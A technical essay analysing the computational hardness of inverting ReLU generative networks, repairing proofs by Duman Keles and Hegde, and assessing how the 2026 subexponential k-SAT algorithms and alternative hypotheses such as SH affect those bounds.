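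A one-layer network now has to output $By-t$, but ReLU would set the negative entries to zero. Duman Keles and Hegde avoid this by stacking the weight matrix $W$ on top of $-W$, and the biases on top of their negatives, so the network computes both $\max(0,a)$ and $\max(0,-a)$ for every entry $a$ of $By-t$. One of these is $|a|$ and the other is 0, so the output has the same $p$-norm as $By-t$ for every $p$. The target is the all-zero vector. For the input $(1,0)$ in the table, the twelve units output $(0,0,1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0,1,2)$, whose entries add up to 5.

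The proof has a small error at the boundary. It sets $\delta=r$, but the closest vector problem accepts a distance of exactly $r$, while approximate inversion requires a distance less than $\delta$. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) defines a version of the closest vector problem whose "no" instances have distance at least $r+\tau$ for some $\tau>0$. Using that version and setting $\delta=r+\tau$ fixes the error.

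### Half of the latent coordinates are idle

The matrix in the proof of Theorem 3 has $2n$ columns for a lattice with $n$ basis vectors. The example would have four latent coordinates, with $b_1$ multiplying $z_1$, $b_2$ multiplying $z_3$, and zero vectors multiplying $z_2$ and $z_4$. Extra rows compute $\alpha(z_1+z_2-1)$ and $\alpha(z_3+z_4-1)$ for a large $\alpha$, so a binary input is acceptable only if exactly one coordinate in each pair is 1, which rules out 12 of the 16 binary inputs.

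If $N=2n$ is the number of latent coordinates, the proof as written gives only $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N/2}$. For 100 coordinates, that is about $2^{50}$ instead of $2^{100}$.

The idle coordinates can be removed. If the inputs are already 0 or 1, the stacked network for $By-t$ takes $y$ itself as its latent vector, and its near matches are exactly the lattice points near $t$. This restores the full exponent, with $N=n$. The pairs probably come from sparse regression, whose hardness proofs Duman Keles and Hegde adapted. In sparse regression, the solver picks a limited number of columns and gives them real coefficients, so a choice between 0 and 1 has to become a choice between two columns. The pairs are also unnecessary in Theorem 4, where earlier layers turn the inputs into exact zeros and ones.

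### Snapping real inputs to 0 or 1

The one-layer network is easy to invert on real inputs, because $\|Bz-t\|_p$ is a convex function of $z$ and standard methods can minimise it. But allowing real inputs can give the wrong answer about whether the formula is satisfiable. The four-clause formula is unsatisfiable, yet the input $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ has distance 4, which is within the tolerance of 5.

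The network in Theorem 4 therefore clamps each coordinate to a value $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and has an additional output $\sum_i|v_i-\tfrac12|$ with the target $n/2$. (Its layers need the same repairs as those of Theorem 2.) The additional output falls short of its target by the total distance of the $v_i$ from their nearest whole numbers. An exact match would require every $v_i$ to be 0 or 1, but a near match only requires each to be within $\delta$ of 0 or 1.

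Such small deviations can spoil the reduction. With $p=3$, a shortfall of 0.01 adds only a millionth to the cube of the distance, while moving $v$ by 0.01 may bring $Bv$ closer to $t$ by much more than that. So two more layers compute

$$y_i=\max\bigl(0,\;1-4\max(0,\tfrac12-v_i)\bigr),$$

which is exactly 0 for $v_i\le\tfrac14$ and exactly 1 for $v_i\ge\tfrac12$. If $\delta<\tfrac14$, any near match produces exact zeros and ones here, and the last layer applies the lattice construction to them.

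In the example, dividing $B$ and $t$ by 40 reduces the tolerance from 5 to 0.125. The input $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ now misses the target $n/2=1$ by 1, so it no longer counts. The input $(0.95,\,0.02)$ snaps to $(1,0)$, which is at distance 0.15. That already exceeds the tolerance before the input's own shortfall of 0.07 is added.

Duman Keles and Hegde treat larger tolerances in an appendix by widening the interval. A simpler method is to multiply the last layer and the target by a constant, which multiplies every distance by the same amount. Readers therefore can't interpret a tolerance without knowing the scale of the outputs.

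### Why even norms are different

For $p=2$, the squared distance $\|By-t\|_2^2$ is a polynomial of degree 2 in the bits $y_i$. A clause such as (x1 OR x2 OR x3) fails exactly when the degree-3 polynomial $(1-y_1)(1-y_2)(1-y_3)$ equals 1. So no choice of rows can put all seven satisfying assignments at one distance and the eighth further away. The same obstacle appears for every even $p$ once the clause length $k$ exceeds $p$. For odd $p$, the absolute values don't cancel, and the distance isn't a polynomial. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that suitable gadgets exist for every clause length unless $p$ is an even integer, so Theorem 3 also holds for $p=1.5$ or $p=\infty$.

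Euclidean distance is easier here. Abboud and Kumar (2025), in *On Beating $2^n$ for the Closest Vector Problem*, solve the 0-or-1 version in about $1.73^n$ steps, provided the coordinates aren't extremely large. They split the basis vectors into three groups and list the $2^{n/3}$ partial sums of each. Every term of the expanded squared distance involves at most two of the three partial sums, so the terms can serve as edge weights in a graph. The nearest lattice point then corresponds to the lightest triangle, and fast matrix multiplication speeds up the search for it. For larger even $p$, they reduced the problem to a weighted form of Max-p-SAT (satisfying as many clauses as possible). Alman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*, have since beaten $2^n$ for Max-p-SAT.

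Duman Keles and Hegde therefore start from graph problems when $p$ is even. Vertex Cover asks whether some $q$ vertices of a graph touch all its edges. Set $z_i=0$ if vertex $i$ is in the cover and $z_i=1$ if not. Each edge between $i$ and $j$ gets the row $2z_i+2z_j-1$, which is $\pm1$ if the cover touches the edge and 3 if it doesn't. A last row, $\sum_i z_i-(n-q)$, checks the size of the cover. The $p$-th power of the distance then equals the number of edges if $z$ describes a cover of size $q$, and is at least 1 larger otherwise. (The proof multiplies the rows by large constants, but it doesn't need them.)

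A triangle has a cover of size 2. The input $(1,0,0)$ gives the edge rows $1,1,-1$ and a last row of 0, so the squared distance is 3. The triangle has no cover of size 1, and for $q=1$ the smallest squared distance is 4.

Half-Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of half its vertices that are all joined to one another, here with a limit on the total weight of their edges. Now $z_i=1$ marks a chosen vertex, and the rows for unconnected pairs have a weight so large that choosing both vertices of such a pair exceeds the tolerance. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan had built nearly the same matrix for cliques.

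Neither proof uses the fact that $p$ is even, since $3^p$ is larger than 1 for every $p$. Theorem 6 adds the snapping layers, and Duman Keles and Hegde omit its proof. (The printed statement still says $z\in\{0,1\}^n$, although the text introduces it as the version for real inputs.)

### A shorter proof for every norm

The closest-vector instances depend on tiny differences in distance. With 1,000 three-literal clauses and $p=1$, solving one means deciding whether the nearest point is at distance 2,000 or at least 2,002. Aggarwal and colleagues raise a possible objection to such instances, which is that an algorithm with a small relative error would be just as useful for nearly all applications. Someone certifying a network might likewise hope that the problem becomes easy when an approximate answer is enough.

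The clause units of the previous section show that near matches are also hard to rule out in the worst case, and that even norms are no easier than odd ones. Duman Keles and Hegde don't use these units for near matches. For inputs of 0 or 1, take a single layer of units $u_j=\max(0,1-s_j)$, where $s_j$ is the number of true literals in clause $j$, and let the target be the all-zero vector. A satisfying assignment hits the target exactly, and any other assignment lands at distance 1 or more in every $\ell_p$ norm. With $n$ latent coordinates, deciding whether any output is closer than 1 to the target is therefore as hard as k-SAT, for both $p=1$ and $p=2$. Abboud and Kumar's algorithm does not apply to this network, because the units discard the negative values that a squared distance would include.

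The gap can be as wide as the whole range of outputs, even for real inputs. Suppose a network has the clamping and snapping layers in front of the clause units. It adds the outputs of the clause units to four times the shortfall, caps the result at 1, and copies it to every pixel of an image, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A satisfying assignment produces a completely black image. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input produces a completely white image, because either the shortfall is at least $\tfrac14$ or the inputs snap to an assignment that violates some clause. Even deciding whether this generator can produce anything darker than mid-grey therefore requires solving k-SAT.

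### Choosing the norm and the tolerance

A generous tolerance therefore doesn't make the worst case easier. It may not capture what the certifier cares about either, because an $\ell_p$ norm compares two images pixel by pixel and knows nothing about what they show. Consider a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide:

| Change to the striped picture | Euclidean distance | Largest pixel difference |
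|---|---|---|
| Shift the stripes sideways by one pixel | 28 | 1 |
| Replace everything with mid-grey | 14 | 0.5 |
| Move every pixel 0.1 towards grey | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Flip four pixels between black and white | 2 | 1 |

Most people would call the shifted stripes the same picture, yet plain grey is closer to the original in both norms. Flipping four pixels gives a distance of 2 whether they look like specks of dust or, in another picture, change a digit on a number plate.

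A certificate with a Euclidean tolerance of 3 can therefore be correct even if the generator produces the same stripes shifted one pixel to the side. Raising the tolerance doesn't help. It would have to exceed 28 to cover the shifted copy, and every possible image of this size is within 28 of the striped one, so no generator would pass.

It's better to describe the acceptable changes explicitly. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the certifier can treat the 25 shifted copies as separate targets. For changes in brightness, it can add an input $b$, limited to, say, $-0.1\le b\le0.1$, which the network subtracts from every pixel to output $G(z)-b$. One certificate then covers the whole range of brightness, but the certifier has to handle one more latent coordinate.

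The choice of norm also affects how easily the forbidden region can be described. In the largest-difference norm, the region is a box, described by two linear inequalities per pixel. A Euclidean ball has a curved boundary that no finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly. Certificates carry over between norms, with some loss. If every output is at least $\delta$ away from the target in Euclidean distance, then in each output some pixel differs from the target by at least $\delta/\sqrt q$, where $q$ is the number of pixels. For the 784 pixels here, a Euclidean tolerance of 2.8 guarantees a difference of only 0.1 in some pixel.

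The tolerance can also account for rounding errors. If rounding changes each output by at most $\eta$, a proof in exact arithmetic that no output comes within $\delta+\eta$ of the target also shows that the deployed network never produces an output within $\delta$ of it.

Another option is to measure distance after passing both images through an encoder $E$, a second network trained to give similar pictures similar outputs. The condition becomes $\|E(G(z))-E(x)\|<\delta$. If both networks use ReLU units, the combination is also a ReLU network with the same latent dimension, so the problem has the same form as before. But a reviewer also has to ask whether two pictures that look alike to a person can have encoder outputs more than $\delta$ apart.

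## What the refutation of SETH does to the bound

OpenAI's preprint *The Exponential Time Hypothesis Is False*, dated 17 October 2026 and revised on 25 October, gives an algorithm that decides k-SAT for every fixed $k$. On a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses it takes

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\cdot2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, where the constant in the exponent depends on $k$. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ tends to zero, so for each $k$ the running time eventually drops below $2^{cn}$, however small $c$ is. The case $k=3$ contradicts ETH, and SETH falls with it. The algorithm is deterministic, and it counts the satisfying assignments instead of only deciding whether there is one.

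OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Such a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the statement and found that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential.

Anthropic had a second algorithm, also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million output tokens. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. According to Lance Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, they aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained.

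### A dial that splits the formula

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the most readable account of OpenAI's method. If the variables of a formula fell into two groups of 50 and no clause mixed the groups, one could count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the counts, which takes $2\cdot2^{50}$ trials instead of $2^{100}$. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their clauses connect all the variables. OpenAI's algorithm therefore embeds the formula in a family of related sums, indexed by a number $T$, some of which do split.

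Dias and Lima's example is (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), which five of the eight assignments satisfy. Each clause can be written as a polynomial that is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. For x1 OR x2, the polynomial is $1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$. Multiplying the two clauses' polynomials and adding up the product over all eight assignments gives 5, the number of satisfying assignments.

The clauses share $x_2$. In the second clause only, replace $x_2$ by the blend $(1-T)x_2+Tx_3$ and compute the sum again:

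- The assignments with $x_3=1$ make the second factor 1, so they contribute 3, the number of ways to satisfy the first clause.
- The assignments with $x_3=0$ make the second factor $(1-T)x_2$, so they contribute $2(1-T)$.

The total is $5-2T$, and its value at $T=0$ is the count we want. At $T=1$ the second clause contains only $x_3$, so the formula splits and the total is the product of two small counts, $3\cdot1=3$. Because the total is linear in $T$, we can use its value 3 and slope $-2$ at $T=1$ to find that it is 5 at $T=0$.

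For a large formula, the sum is a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm computes its values and several derivatives at special settings of $T$. No setting removes every link between groups, so the algorithm also uses a few summaries of each group, such as how many of its variables are true. It tries every combination of summary values, and the groups are independent once those values are fixed.

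Using smaller groups requires more summaries, and using fewer settings of $T$ requires more derivatives. To balance the two, OpenAI's construction uses groups whose share of the variables shrinks as $n$ grows. This gives an exponent of $n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}$, slightly larger than the one in the bound stated above, which an appendix proves by a different method.

Anthropic's algorithm works on a network of $K$ nodes in which every two nodes share a string of bits. Each node has a table of values indexed by the strings it shares, and the task is to multiply the nodes' table entries for each possible choice of strings and add up the products. Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that the algorithm rewrites this sum as a signed combination of easier ones, merges groups of nodes, and repeats. Each level of the recursion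 squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and divides the running-time exponent per shared bit by $\sqrt2$. Squaring $K$ doubles $\log K$, so the exponent per bit falls like $1/\sqrt{\log K}$, which produces the square root in the running time.

### A true theorem with a false premise

Duman Keles and Hegde's Theorem 2 assumes SETH, so it is still correct as an implication, but we can no longer use it to conclude anything about range membership.

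The bound may well still be true. Refuting it would require a fast algorithm for all four-layer networks of width $Cn$, and the new algorithms only help with networks that can be translated compactly into k-SAT. For four-layer networks in general, enumerating activation patterns still takes $2^{O(n\log n)}$ steps, which is more than $2^n$.

The new algorithms take subexponential time to solve the formulas behind the clause networks in the proof and behind the previous section's generator, which produces only black or only white images. These networks were the evidence that inversion takes $2^n$ steps, but for large $n$ they are easier to invert than that. They are still not easy in any everyday sense. As Brunner and colleagues note, the exponent is still $n^{1-o(1)}$, so for large $n$ it exceeds $n^{0.99}$, and a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 survives.

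### Which networks become easier

For a generator whose latent coordinates are bits, we want a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the generator can produce the target, with as few extra variables as possible. We can write a condition on the network as clauses in two ways.

If the condition involves at most $k$ bits, we can rule out each forbidden setting of those bits with its own clause. For example, suppose the target requires the unit $\max(0,\,3z_1-2z_2+0.5z_3)$ to output 1. Of the eight settings, only $(1,1,0)$ works, so seven clauses with three literals each express the condition. This encoding adds no variables and works for any weights.

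If the condition involves many bits, one can break the calculation into $s$ logic gates and give each gate's output its own variable, which adds $s$ variables. A gate that computes $c=a\text{ OR }b$ becomes the clauses (NOT a OR c), (NOT b OR c) and (a OR b OR NOT c). This is the Tseitin encoding, which Brunner and colleagues use to convert formulas with long clauses into 3-SAT.

The combined formula has $N=n+s$ variables, and OpenAI's algorithm takes $2^{O(N\log\log N/\sqrt{\log N})}$ steps on it. The number of clauses hardly matters, since it only enters through a polynomial factor. If $s$ is at most a constant times $n$, the running time is subexponential in the latent dimension. (A little more is affordable: $s/n$ may grow, provided it grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$.)

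A network becomes easier to certify if each output pixel depends on at most a fixed number $k$ of latent bits. With $L$ layers of units that take $r$ inputs each, a pixel depends on at most $r^L$ bits, which is 27 for three layers of three-input units. Near matches are no harder to express than exact ones when distance means the largest pixel difference, because each pixel then has its own tolerance. Euclidean distance adds up the squared errors of all the pixels, so expressing it takes extra gates to compute the sum.

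In Majdoddin's account, the exponent in Anthropic's theorem is $O(k^2n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})$, where $k$ is the number of inputs. The factor $k^2$ cancels the saving unless $k$ grows more slowly than the fourth root of $\log n$.

A network is also easier to certify if its whole circuit has near-linear size. Some units can then take input from a large share of the latent vector, as long as the total number of connections is proportional to $n$ and the weights have a fixed number of digits. All the clauses in the resulting formula come from gates, so it has only a few clauses per variable. OpenAI's algorithm has a better bound for such formulas, $2^{O(N/\sqrt{\log N})}$.

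The algorithms count satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether any exist. Each setting of the latent bits determines the values of all the gates, so this count equals the number of latent vectors that produce the target. Dividing it by $2^n$ gives the exact probability that a uniformly random latent vector produces it. Majdoddin adds that Anthropic's recursion can compute, for every $j$, how many assignments satisfy exactly $j$ clauses of a 3-SAT formula, in $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ steps. The two-layer clause network outputs the number of unsatisfied clauses, so this one computation gives the network's entire range on $\pm1$ inputs.

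The problem is worse for ordinary latent vectors because they contain floating-point numbers. A unit that takes three single-precision coordinates as input imposes a condition on 96 bits, so $k=96$ and the factor $k^2$ in Anthropic's exponent is 9,216.

### Why dense networks gain nothing

In a dense layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ units, every unit takes the whole latent vector as input, so the layer has $n^2$ weights. Writing each unit's condition directly would take possibly $2^n$ clauses, each with up to $n$ literals. Using gates keeps the clauses short but adds about $n^2$ variables to the formula.

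For $n=512$, the encoding has about 262,000 variables. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the better of OpenAI's two bounds then gives about $2^{74{,}000}$ steps, whereas trying all the latent vectors takes $2^{512}$ evaluations of the network. The comparison does not improve for larger networks, because the encoding multiplies the number of variables by $n$ while the algorithm divides the exponent by less than a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$.

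A better circuit for the layer wouldn't make the method work. There are $2^{n^2}$ different layers with weights $\pm1$, but circuits with $s$ gates can compute only about $2^{O(s\log s)}$ different functions, so most such layers need on the order of $n^2/\log n$ gates, which is still far more than $n$. Trained weights might have structure that allows a smaller circuit, but someone would have to find that structure.

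*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) describes the same dilemma for a graph problem. The vertices form a $k\times k$ grid, and the task is to pick one vertex from each row so that every two chosen vertices are adjacent. There are $k^k$, or $2^{k\log k}$, ways to pick one vertex per row. If $\log k$ bits encode the choice in each row, a condition on two rows involves $2\log k$ bits, so the clauses get longer as $k$ grows. Giving every vertex its own variable keeps the clauses short but requires $k^2$ variables. Neither encoding yields a better algorithm for the general problem.

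### The source problems one at a time

The six theorems of Duman Keles and Hegde start from four source problems, and the refutation affects these differently.

| Theorems | Source problem | Best running time now |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | k-SAT, for each fixed $k$ | subexponential |
| 3, 4 | closest vector, odd $p$, coefficients 0 or 1 | no speed-up known |
| 5, 6 | Vertex Cover | subexponential |
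| 5, 6 | Half-Clique, all edge weights equal | subexponential |
| 5, 6 | Half-Clique, arbitrary edge weights | about $1.73^n$ |

Theorems 3 and 4 reduce the closest vector problem to approximate inversion without assuming SETH. SETH was needed only to argue that the closest vector problem is hard, by encoding k-SAT formulas as lattices. The refutation makes the problem easier on lattices that encode formulas, since one can recover the formula and solve it faster, but not on lattices in general.

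A network with just two units shows why. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $t$ be positive whole numbers, and let the network output

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_i a_iz_i-t\Bigr),\qquad\max\Bigl(0,\;t-\sum_i a_iz_i\Bigr)$$

for inputs $z_i$ of 0 or 1. It produces $(0,0)$ exactly when some of the numbers add up to $t$. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9, for instance, it can do so for $t=12$ but not for $t=10$. This is the Subset Sum problem, and it is also a closest vector problem in one dimension. A miss is always by at least 1, so in every $\ell_p$ norm the question with a tolerance of 1 is just as hard as the exact one.

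Fortnow notes that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, whose best algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The numbers in hard instances have about $n$ binary digits each, so adding them up takes on the order of $n^2$ gates. The Subset Sum network has only two units, but its weights take about $n^2$ bits to write down, so the number of units is a poor guide to which networks have become easier to certify.

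Vertex Cover did become easier. In the network for Theorem 5, $z_i=0$ puts vertex $i$ in the cover, so each edge becomes the clause (NOT z_i OR NOT z_j). The only other condition is on the size of the cover, which a circuit with about $5n$ gates can compute by counting the zeros. A graph with 100 vertices needs about 600 variables and at most 4,950 edge clauses, plus the clauses for the gates. The number of variables is proportional to $n$ even when the graph has $n^2/2$ edges, so the problem can be solved in $2^{o(n)}$ steps.

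Duman Keles and Hegde use two versions of Half-Clique. The plain version, with no limit on edge weights, has the same encoding as Vertex Cover, except that the clauses stand for pairs of vertices not joined by an edge, and the circuit checks that exactly half the vertices are chosen. This version is therefore subexponential too.

But their proof uses the version with a limit on the total edge weight. If the weights vary, the formula must sum over all pairs of chosen vertices, with up to $n^2/2$ terms. The encoding then needs about as many gates as a dense layer, so the refutation gives no speed-up. The triangle method that Abboud and Kumar used for lattices is still faster than $2^n$. It works here with the vertices split into three groups, because each edge weight involves at most two groups, and it takes about $1.73^n$ steps if the weights aren't extremely large. That is consistent with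 a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(n)}$, but ETH is no longer a reason to believe that such a bound holds.

(Their argument that Half-Clique is hard under ETH also had a gap. It says that Half-Clique is a special case of Clique, which is hard, but a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Padding fixes this. To look for a clique of $q<n/2$ vertices, add $n-2q$ vertices joined to everything, and to look for a larger one, add $2q-n$ isolated vertices. Either way the clique becomes exactly half the graph, which at most doubles in size.)

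### How large a formula has to be

The bounds describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit. For any particular size one needs the constants, which several people worked out within days. Szeider asked at what size OpenAI's algorithm starts to do anything other than try all the assignments. Dias and Lima looked for the crossover point with exhaustive search, which is the size from which the proved running time is shorter. Majdoddin looked for the crossover point with the best earlier algorithms.

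| Algorithm | What happens at this size | Size | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | stops being exhaustive search | about $2^{10^{10}}$ variables | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix | stops being exhaustive search | $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix, few clauses per variable | proved bound can drop below $2^n$ | over $2^{10^9}$ variables and clauses | Dias and Lima |
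| Anthropic, one clause per variable, original | beats earlier algorithms | $2^{33858}$ clauses | Majdoddin |
| The same, improved | beats earlier algorithms | about $2^{420}$ clauses | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula, original | beats earlier algorithms | $2^{2.2\cdot10^{12}}$ variables | Majdoddin |
| The same, improved | beats earlier algorithms | $2^{8.6\cdot10^9}$ variables | Majdoddin |

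The observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, or $2^{266}$, so nobody could write down a formula of even the smallest of these sizes. Majdoddin's crossover points use only the main term of the running time, so they are lower bounds on the true ones.

Better constants alone won't make the sizes practical. When the saving is a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$, doubling it requires quadrupling $\log n$, which means raising $n$ to the fourth power. Majdoddin also proved that no grid algorithm, his term for a class that contains Anthropic's recursion, can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, whatever its constants. This doesn't exclude a practical subexponential algorithm of some other kind.

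For latent vectors of realistic size, one might hope to sidestep the constants by simply evaluating $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, the fraction of the exponent that remains if the hidden constant is 1:

| $n$ | With natural logarithms | With logarithms to base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
| $2^{64}$ | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| $2^{1024}$ | 0.25 | 0.31 |

At $n=512$, the first column would mean $2^{375}$ steps instead of $2^{512}$, and the second would mean $2^{541}$. Both are valid readings of the bound, because changing the base of the logarithms only changes the hidden constant. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether a generator with 512 latent bits gains anything. OpenAI's preprint uses natural logarithms, but a hidden constant of 3 would raise the exponent from 375 to 1,126. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound beats $2^n$ only beyond $n\approx10^{126}$ with this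 constant, and only beyond $n\approx10^{3517}$ with a constant of 10.

Even the favourable column shows no progress at practical sizes. A simple randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, decades older than the new one, takes $1.5^n$ steps, which corresponds to a fraction of 0.585. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the new fraction doesn't fall below 0.585 until $n$ reaches about $10^{17}$, and one latent vector of that length would take up 400,000 terabytes in single precision.

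The splitting method itself cannot split the variables at such sizes. According to Dias and Lima, OpenAI's main construction divides the variables into roughly $\sqrt{\log n}/(\log\log n)^2$ groups. With natural logarithms and no further constant, this formula gives 0.75 groups at $n=512$ and 0.62 at $n=2^{1024}$. A split needs at least two groups, and the formula reaches two when $n$ has about 25,000 digits.

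## Reasons for hardness that do not rest on SETH

Range membership for ReLU networks is in NP, so proving that no polynomial-time algorithm decides it would prove that P ≠ NP. Such a proof seems far away. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that nobody has even shown that some function in NP needs circuits of more than linear size. Any argument for hardness therefore has to rely on an unproven assumption. Several unrefuted assumptions can replace SETH, but the bounds they give vary widely in strength.

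### From P ≠ NP to the Satisfiability Hypothesis

Clause networks encode 3-SAT, so a polynomial-time algorithm for range membership would make P equal to NP. P ≠ NP is the safest assumption available, but it rules out very little. It is compatible with an algorithm that evaluates a network with $n$ latent coordinates $2^{n^{0.1}}$ times. This number is not polynomial in $n$, but it is less than 4 when $n$ is 512 and about 16 when $n$ is a million.

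The hypothesis from 1990 that survived the refutation of ETH excludes much more. Stearns and Hunt conjectured that for every fixed $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm solves CNF-SAT (k-SAT without a limit on clause length) in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on formulas of length $L$. This is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, or SH. Brunner and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with $L$ replaced by the number of variables plus clauses, or by the number of variables alone. It carries over to generators as follows:

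> If SH holds, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm decides range membership in time $2^{N^{1-\varepsilon}}$ times a polynomial in the network's size for all four-layer ReLU networks with $N$ latent coordinates and width at most $3N$.

To see why, take a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses and build its four-layer network, but add $m$ latent coordinates that no clause uses. The network then has $N=n+m$ latent coordinates, and its widest layer has $m+2N\le3N$ units. An algorithm that beat the bound would solve the formula in about $2^{(n+m)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, which would contradict SH. The constant in the width bound is only 3, whereas sparsification made it enormous in the SETH version.

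The network has at most $10N$ nonzero weights, but storing them as full matrices, mostly zeros, takes about $5N^2$ entries. Brunner and colleagues' transfer theorem allows any polynomial factor in the length of the description, so the bound in terms of $N$ is the same either way. In terms of the number $S$ of stored entries, however, full matrices weaken the bound to $2^{S^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$. The number of weights therefore does not belong in the exponent. A generator with 512 latent bits and a billion weights has $2^{512}$ inputs to try, and the number of weights affects only how long each trial takes.

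The same argument works for near matches. The generator that produces only black or only white images also has one latent coordinate per variable, so under SH no algorithm can tell in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps whether it ever produces a black image. The same bound holds for randomised algorithms under the randomised version of SH.

According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, SH excludes an exponent of $s^{0.99}$, where $s$ is the formula size, but allows $s/\log s$. For $n=512$, an exponent of $n/\log_2n$ means about $2^{57}$ steps, which a large computing cluster could manage. SH supports the claim that the exponent grows almost as fast as the latent dimension, but like SETH it doesn't give the number of steps for a particular dimension.

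### Wide networks and long clauses

For networks of unrestricted width, a bound as strong as the original could still follow from a hypothesis weaker than SETH. Under this hypothesis, for every $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm solves CNF-SAT with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of any length in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ times a polynomial in $m$. Brunner and colleagues note that the 2026 algorithms do not refute this hypothesis.

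Clause units work for clauses of any length. So if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm decides range membership for all four-layer networks in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ times a polynomial in the network's size. This is Duman Keles and Hegde's bound without the restriction to linear width.

We can't get the linear width back by sparsifying, because nobody has a suitable sparsification lemma for clauses of unlimited length. In fact, formulas with a linear number of clauses have become easier, however long the clauses are. This follows from a trick that Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, use for counting. They replace each long clause by a new bit $s$ that may be 1 only if every literal in the clause is false. (This takes one two-literal clause per literal.) A solution counts as $+1$ if an even number of these new bits are 1,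 and as $-1$ otherwise:

- If an assignment makes the long clause true, $s$ must be 0, and the assignment contributes 1.
- If it makes the clause false, $s$ can be 0 or 1, and the two contributions cancel.

The signed total equals the number of satisfying assignments of the original formula. One can compute it by counting the positive and negative solutions separately, using two 3-SAT formulas with about $n+2m$ variables each, and subtracting. If $m$ is proportional to $n$, the new algorithms do this in subexponential time.

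Clause networks are an exception to the rule that dense layers gain nothing from the refutation. A clause unit adds only two variables even if it uses every latent coordinate, because on $\pm1$ inputs it only checks whether all its literals are false. Units with general weights have no such shortcut. A clause network could therefore still require nearly $2^n$ steps only if it is wider than linear, by a factor of at least about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$.

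### Deep networks can simulate any circuit

Greater depth allows an even weaker assumption. If $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, ReLU units can compute all the basic logic gates. NOT $a$ is $\max(0,1-a)$, and the gates with two inputs work like this:

| $a$ | $b$ | AND: $\max(0,a+b-1)$ | NOR: $\max(0,1-a-b)$ | OR: $\max(0,1-\mathrm{NOR})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
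| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A unit can also pass a bit to the next layer unchanged, since $\max(0,a)=a$ for $a\in\{0,1\}$. A network can therefore simulate any Boolean circuit layer by layer, using a number of units polynomial in the number of gates. For real latent coordinates, we first apply the usual clamp. At the corners, $\max(v_i,0)$ is the circuit's $i$-th input bit. The network also outputs $\sum_i|v_i|$ as a second coordinate, so the target $(1,n)$ is reachable exactly when the circuit outputs 1 on some input.

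Circuit-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output 1. The network built from a circuit has one latent coordinate for each of the circuit's $n$ inputs. A method that decided range membership for deep networks in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps, times a polynomial in network size, would therefore beat exhaustive search for Circuit-SAT by the same margin.

The converse also holds when the latent inputs are bits and the weights have finite precision. The network's arithmetic can be written as logic gates, and adding a few gates to compare the output with the target gives a circuit with the same $n$ inputs. So exhaustive search over the latent bits is essentially optimal for deep networks if and only if it is essentially optimal for Circuit-SAT. Paturi (2018), in *Genesis of ETH and SETH*, makes the general point that any problem in NP reduces to Circuit-SAT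 in a way that preserves the problem's natural measure of difficulty.

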